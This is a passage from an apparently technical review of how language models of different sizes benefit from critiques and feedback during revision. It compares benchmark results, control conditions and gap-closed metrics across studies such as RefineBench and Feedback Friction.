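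A larger teacher isn't always better. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model got a more useful training signal from its own correct solutions than from larger models. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter teacher gave the best signal on one of the tasks. The study compared the direction of training updates, not final scores, but its results fit the finding that CodeGen-Mono learned little from reference solutions in an unfamiliar style.

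SDPO is different because the model has to be its own teacher. Hübotter and colleagues partly solved the problem this creates by combining SDPO with GRPO, giving 90% of the weight to GRPO's advantages. The combination clearly helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

The most serious obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to select which outputs to train on, and this depends more on the task than on the size of the model. For example, researchers can use tests to select programs written by a model of any size. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), models generated and checked their own training data, and even Qwen3-0.6B improved by 2 to 4 points in mathematics, science and programming. This improvement doesn't show how well the model checked its data, since GPT-3 also seemed to benefit from training on unselected initial summaries.

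Many alignment tasks are more like summarization than programming, because no test suite can check whether a revision is honest about a risk or respects what the user wants. A selector for such tasks also has to be able to reject every revision, whereas ILF's selector for summaries always kept the best of five. If only 2% of revisions were good, more than 90% of tasks would have no good revision among the five, so most of the training examples would be bad even if the selector ranked revisions perfectly. Developers would then need a better reviser, or a judge that can recognize when none of the revisions is good enough.

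## Comparing the cases: critique use and base capability

A model's score with a critic depends on its base capability as well as on how much the critiques help. In an experiment by Cupiał and colleagues on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 70% with a critic's help, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 52%. But GPT-OSS-120B got 55% right with its first answer and 68% when it retried without a critic. The critic added only 2 points to that, compared with 27 points for Llama.

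A larger model may produce better revisions only because it can solve the problem on a second try or had less left to fix. Researchers have tried to separate these effects from critique use by comparing revisions made with and without a critique, giving models unrelated critiques, setting a target accuracy, and calculating the fraction of the gap closed.

### Revisions without a critique

A run without critiques shows how much a model improves by trying again. The model can either see its old output or start afresh, and this choice can decide the result. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 combinations of model and task where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each model got four more attempts under several conditions. The published totals and differences give these results:

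| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |

Adding the facts to the failed program more than tripled the number of solutions, but this was no more than fresh attempts produced. Seeing the failed program apparently reduced the number of solutions, and the facts made up for that loss.

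*Feedback That Backfires* found a similar imbalance. In code repair, the presence of the old program had about 61 times as much influence as the content of the error message on whether a model wrote the same program again. For tool calls, the ratio was about 6 to 1.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can help it. Yen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate on programming tasks was 17 to 26 points higher with this message than with independent attempts, presumably because the model could find the fault itself. The solve rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash rose or fell by at most 3.3 points. A comparison that uses this message as its no-critique condition will therefore understate the total value of feedback more for some models than for others.

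On some tasks, a detailed critique helps no more than letting the model try again. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models planning puzzles and let them continue from where they had stopped. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini each matched its best score, 18%, when merely prompted again. Llama 3.1 8B solved no puzzles even with feedback. But it gained 27 points from a critic on Omni-MATH, so its failure on the puzzles suggests low base capability more than a general inability to use critiques.

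The comparison also needs a score that detects whether the requested change was made. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two revisions was better, one made with a user's comment and one without. For the larger of their two revisers, Gemini picked the revision made without the comment in 38% of cases and the one made with it in 27%, although the comments had led to more repairs. In the 205 cases where only the revision with the comment had fixed the fault, Gemini picked that revision just 55% of the time. A benchmark scored by such a judge could make critiques appear harmful.

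### Unrelated critiques

Any critique makes a model's prompt longer and suggests that something is wrong. Researchers can hold both effects fixed and change only the advice by giving the model a critique of a different output. Chen and colleagues used this method to show that a 6.1-billion-parameter model used human critiques, even though it rarely repaired the program.

The evidence that such small models use the content of test feedback is weak. İşcan's experiment compared the real facts with generic advice in the same layout, which is less likely than an unrelated critique to mislead the model. The real facts produced 15 more solutions, which suggests that their content mattered, but the difference was reversed in a small separate sample. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a related study, found that an empty version of the feedback did slightly better than the real one, by 12 to 10. These experiments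 didn't include critiques written by people or larger models.

### Target accuracy

The target accuracy in the Feedback Friction experiments accounts for poor critiques, but it treats every problem with a good critique as solvable. A stricter test would count a problem as solvable only if at least one model solved it with hints. Jiang and colleagues report that all three Llama models failed on the same five of the 30 AIME problems, so the target for these models would be 25 out of 30, or 83%. Llama 4 Maverick, at 73%, would then be about three problems short. On GPQA, all three models failed on only two of the same questions, so the target would stay close to 100%. This test is also biased, because a model with ten attempts sometimes succeeds by luck.

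### The fraction of the gap closed

A model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 10% can gain 90. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement puts them on the same scale:

$$g = \frac{\text{score after critique} - \text{score before}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score before}}.$$

On RefineBench, GPT-5 rose from 27.5 to 79.0, so it closed 51.5/72.5, or 71%, of its gap. The scores that Lee and colleagues published give these results:

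| Model | First answer | Points gained after critiques | Fraction of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 28.7 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 65.0 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 58.8 | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 72.1 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 71% |

GPT-5 gained fewer points than the largest Llama but closed a larger fraction of its gap. Measuring from each model's score after five turns without critiques, instead of from its first answer, changes these fractions by less than one percentage point. The token limit may have limited GPT-5's performance.

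The measure can still mislead, because a stronger model's remaining problems are usually harder. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems, and a critique lets any model solve 90% of the easy ones it missed and 30% of the hard ones. If a small model solves only 10 easy problems without critiques, critiques let it solve 51 of the 90 it missed, or 57%. If a large model solves every easy problem and 10 hard ones without critiques, they let it solve only 12 of the 40 it missed, or 30%. The small model closes nearly twice as much of its gap, even though both models use critiques equally well.

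A similar pattern seems to appear on Omni-MATH. The table uses Cupiał and colleagues' scores for eight revisers that all did best with the same critic, Gemma4-26B. Each model had up to ten attempts. The last column uses the score after retries as the score before the critique.

| Model | First answer | Retries alone | With critic | Gap closed, from first answer | Gap closed, from retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
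| Llama 1B | 4.3 | 11.1 | 28.3 | 25% | 19% |
| Llama 3B | 11.3 | 22.9 | 46.7 | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 8B | 11.0 | 24.6 | 51.8 | 46% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 6.6 | 22.3 | 41.6 | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.1 | 40.0 | 65.4 | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.6 | 34.4 | 68.0 | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.7 | 65.1 | 70.1 | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.7 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 33% | 6% |

Llama 8B closed 46% of its gap, while GPT-OSS-120B closed only 33%. But Llama's final score was lower than GPT-OSS-120B's score on its first answers, so Llama could have closed 46% of its gap without solving any problem that GPT-OSS-120B had initially missed.

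The result also depends on the maximum score used to measure the gap. None of the thirteen models in the study scored above 72.9% on Omni-MATH, perhaps because the critics couldn't solve the remaining problems either. With 72.9% as the maximum, Llama 8B closed 66% of its gap and GPT-OSS-120B closed 82%, which reverses their order. Similarly, critiques closed 27% of the gap between the GPT-3 summaries and a perfect score, but 44% of the gap between them and the annotators' own summaries.

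Comparisons within a family are more reliable when the models start from similar scores. The 3B and 8B Llama models both started at about 11%, and the larger one gained somewhat more from the critic. The 4B and 9B Qwen models also started close together and showed a similar result. Even the 1B Llama scored 17 points higher with the critic than with retrying, so critique use seems to improve gradually with size here.

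### Separating critique use from general ability

With enough models, one could use each one's general ability to predict how well it should revise, then check which do better or worse than predicted. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) offers a way to make the prediction. It describes about 100 public models by a few underlying abilities, estimated from their scores on standard tests.

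*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that these abilities are the first three principal components of the test scores, the three weighted combinations that capture the most variation between models. An S-shaped curve then predicts performance on a new task from these components. The predictions were more accurate than those based on parameter count or training computation, and they covered some abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly.

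*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates more specific skills, including instruction following. That skill is relevant to using critiques, but a model can follow a new instruction well and still be bad at revising its own text.

To apply this approach to critique use, one could fit

$$\operatorname{logit}(S_i) = \alpha + \beta^{\top} a_i + \gamma \operatorname{logit}(R_i) + u_i,$$

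where $S_i$ is model $i$'s score with critiques, $R_i$ its score after revising without them, and $a_i$ its general abilities. The logit turns a score between 0 and 1 into a number without an upper or lower limit. The remainder $u_i$ would show whether the model benefited more from critiques than its abilities predict, although it would also contain noise and any special skill at the task. No one appears to have published such an analysis.

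RefineBench's 34 models allow a cruder check. Models with better first answers tended to close more of their gap, with a rank correlation of about 0.74. But DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B all scored between 8.1 and 8.5 on their first answers, and they closed 91%, 68%, 93% and 87% of their gaps, respectively. First-answer scores alone evidently don't determine how much a model gains. The four models may still differ in base capability, since the score counts only answers that meet the entire checklist.

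Yen and colleagues compared the benefits of feedback and independent attempts across 26 pairs of models and benchmarks. Scores after five attempts correlated at 0.68 between the two methods. When they subtracted the first-attempt score, the correlation fell to −0.08. This suggests that a model's gain from independent attempts is a poor predictor of its gain from feedback, but the estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, and 11 of the 26 pairs gained nothing from independent attempts.

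### The cases side by side

The studies differ in more than model size. In the table, "tuned" includes instruction tuning and reasoning training.

| Study | Sizes | Training | Source of critique | Score | Control | Where improvement began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheurer and colleagues, word removal | 350M–175B | Plain and tuned | Program | Exact match | None | 175B; the next size down was 6.7B |
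| Austin and colleagues | One model, probably 137B | Plain | People | Tests passed | Fresh attempts | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues | 6.1B | Code, then example revisions | People | Tests passed | Unrelated critique | 6.1B, the only size |
| Saunders and colleagues | Five, unpublished | Example revisions | The model itself | Wins against first summary | Revision without critique | Only in larger models |
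| MINT | 7B–70B | Plain and tuned | GPT-4 | Problems solved | Told only "wrong" | 7B, the smallest shown here |
| ConvCodeWorld | 6.7B–70B shown here | Tuned | GPT-4o | Tests passed | Other kinds of feedback | 6.7B, the smallest |
| Lee and colleagues | 1B–405B, some unpublished | Tuned | Checklist | Every item met | Revision without critique | 1.5B for Qwen; 1B–3B for Llama |
| Jiang and colleagues | 70B and up, some unpublished | Tuned | GPT-4.1 mini | Right answers | Told only "wrong"; target accuracy | 70B, the smallest known size |
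| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 8B and one unpublished | Tuned | Simulated and real users | Faults fixed | Revision without critique | 8B, the smaller model |
| Cupiał and colleagues | 1B–120B | Tuned | Other models | Problems solved | Retries | 1B, the smallest |
| İşcan | 0.5B–1.5B | Code | Failed tests | Tests passed | Generic advice; fresh attempts | No gain over fresh attempts |

Only two of these studies found a benefit confined to large models: the word-removal test, which had no control and used all-or-nothing scoring, and the study by Saunders and colleagues, in which each model wrote its own critiques. In most of the others, improvement began at or near the smallest size tested. Cupiał and colleagues come closest to a fair test of size because they compared several models from the same families, with retries as a control, but they didn't use unrelated critiques or human critics.

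### Why RefineBench and Feedback Friction differ

The results of RefineBench and Feedback Friction disagree less than they first appear to. RefineBench seems to show that good models use critiques almost perfectly, while Feedback Friction shows them getting stuck. But Llama 4 Maverick, which was tested in both, reached 96.5% on GPQA in Feedback Friction and only 59.2% on RefineBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also tested in both, reached 93.3% on RefineBench but stayed well below its target on AIME in Feedback Friction.

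The number of attempts can't explain Claude's difficulty on AIME, because Feedback Friction allowed ten attempts and RefineBench only five. The scoring rule doesn't explain it either, because a model in Feedback Friction could never lose credit for a correct answer.

The more likely reason is that the critiques leave the model different amounts of work. A RefineBench checklist lists what the answer must contain. If a law essay leaves out a required argument, the checklist includes it, and the model only has to write it. A hint on an AIME problem can show where the reasoning went wrong, but the filter hides the final answer, so the model still has to find it.

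The contrast is less sharp in mathematics, because RefineBench's checklists usually still leave calculations to do, though they can divide a solution into steps, as in the marble problem. About 48% of RefineBench's problems are in mathematics or statistics. GPT-4.1 passed 95.5% of all problems, so it passed at least about 91% of the problems in those two subjects. Either the listed steps help a great deal, or the judge accepts some wrong solutions. AIME doesn't need such a judge, because each answer is a single number that a program can check.

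Yen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that it matters whether the critic knows the requirements. On tasks that require reasoning from specialist knowledge, five models went on to meet 73.8% of the requirements they had first missed when the critic knew the grading criteria. They met 36.8% when the critic didn't know the criteria, and 36.5% when they made independent attempts without feedback. A critique may therefore help no more than another attempt if the critic doesn't know the grading criteria.

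In one of these tasks, the model acts as a strength coach for women, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest workout. The model must refuse and give the user's gender as the reason, a requirement it might not guess. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused all five times but cited the netball team, even after feedback. Stating a requirement helps on average, but the model may still fail to meet it.

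The form of the feedback can also change how much models differ. On a benchmark of complex instructions, models received a verdict on each requirement, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 33 points with independent attempts to 7 points with feedback. On a programming benchmark, models received details of failed tests and had to find the fault themselves, and the gap grew from 11 to 52 points. The benchmarks had only 30 and 40 tasks and used different models, but the results fit the idea that base capability matters more when the feedback leaves more to work out.

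A better-informed critic may still leave that work to the reviser. When Cupiał and colleagues gave critics the final answers to language puzzles, the share that revisers solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On Omni-MATH, the share solved, averaged over ten attempts, rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving critics the full solution helped no more than giving them the answer. Critics were not allowed to reveal the answers, though a separate audit found that up to 5% of their messages leaked useful information. On the mathematics problems, the critiques probably didn't supply a step that the revisers were missing.

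A direct test would give the same models both kinds of critique on the same problems and check the answers with a program. If checklists brought the AIME scores close to 100%, most of the plateau would come from what the hints leave out. If the scores stayed low, RefineBench's subjects or its lenient grading would be more likely to explain the difference.
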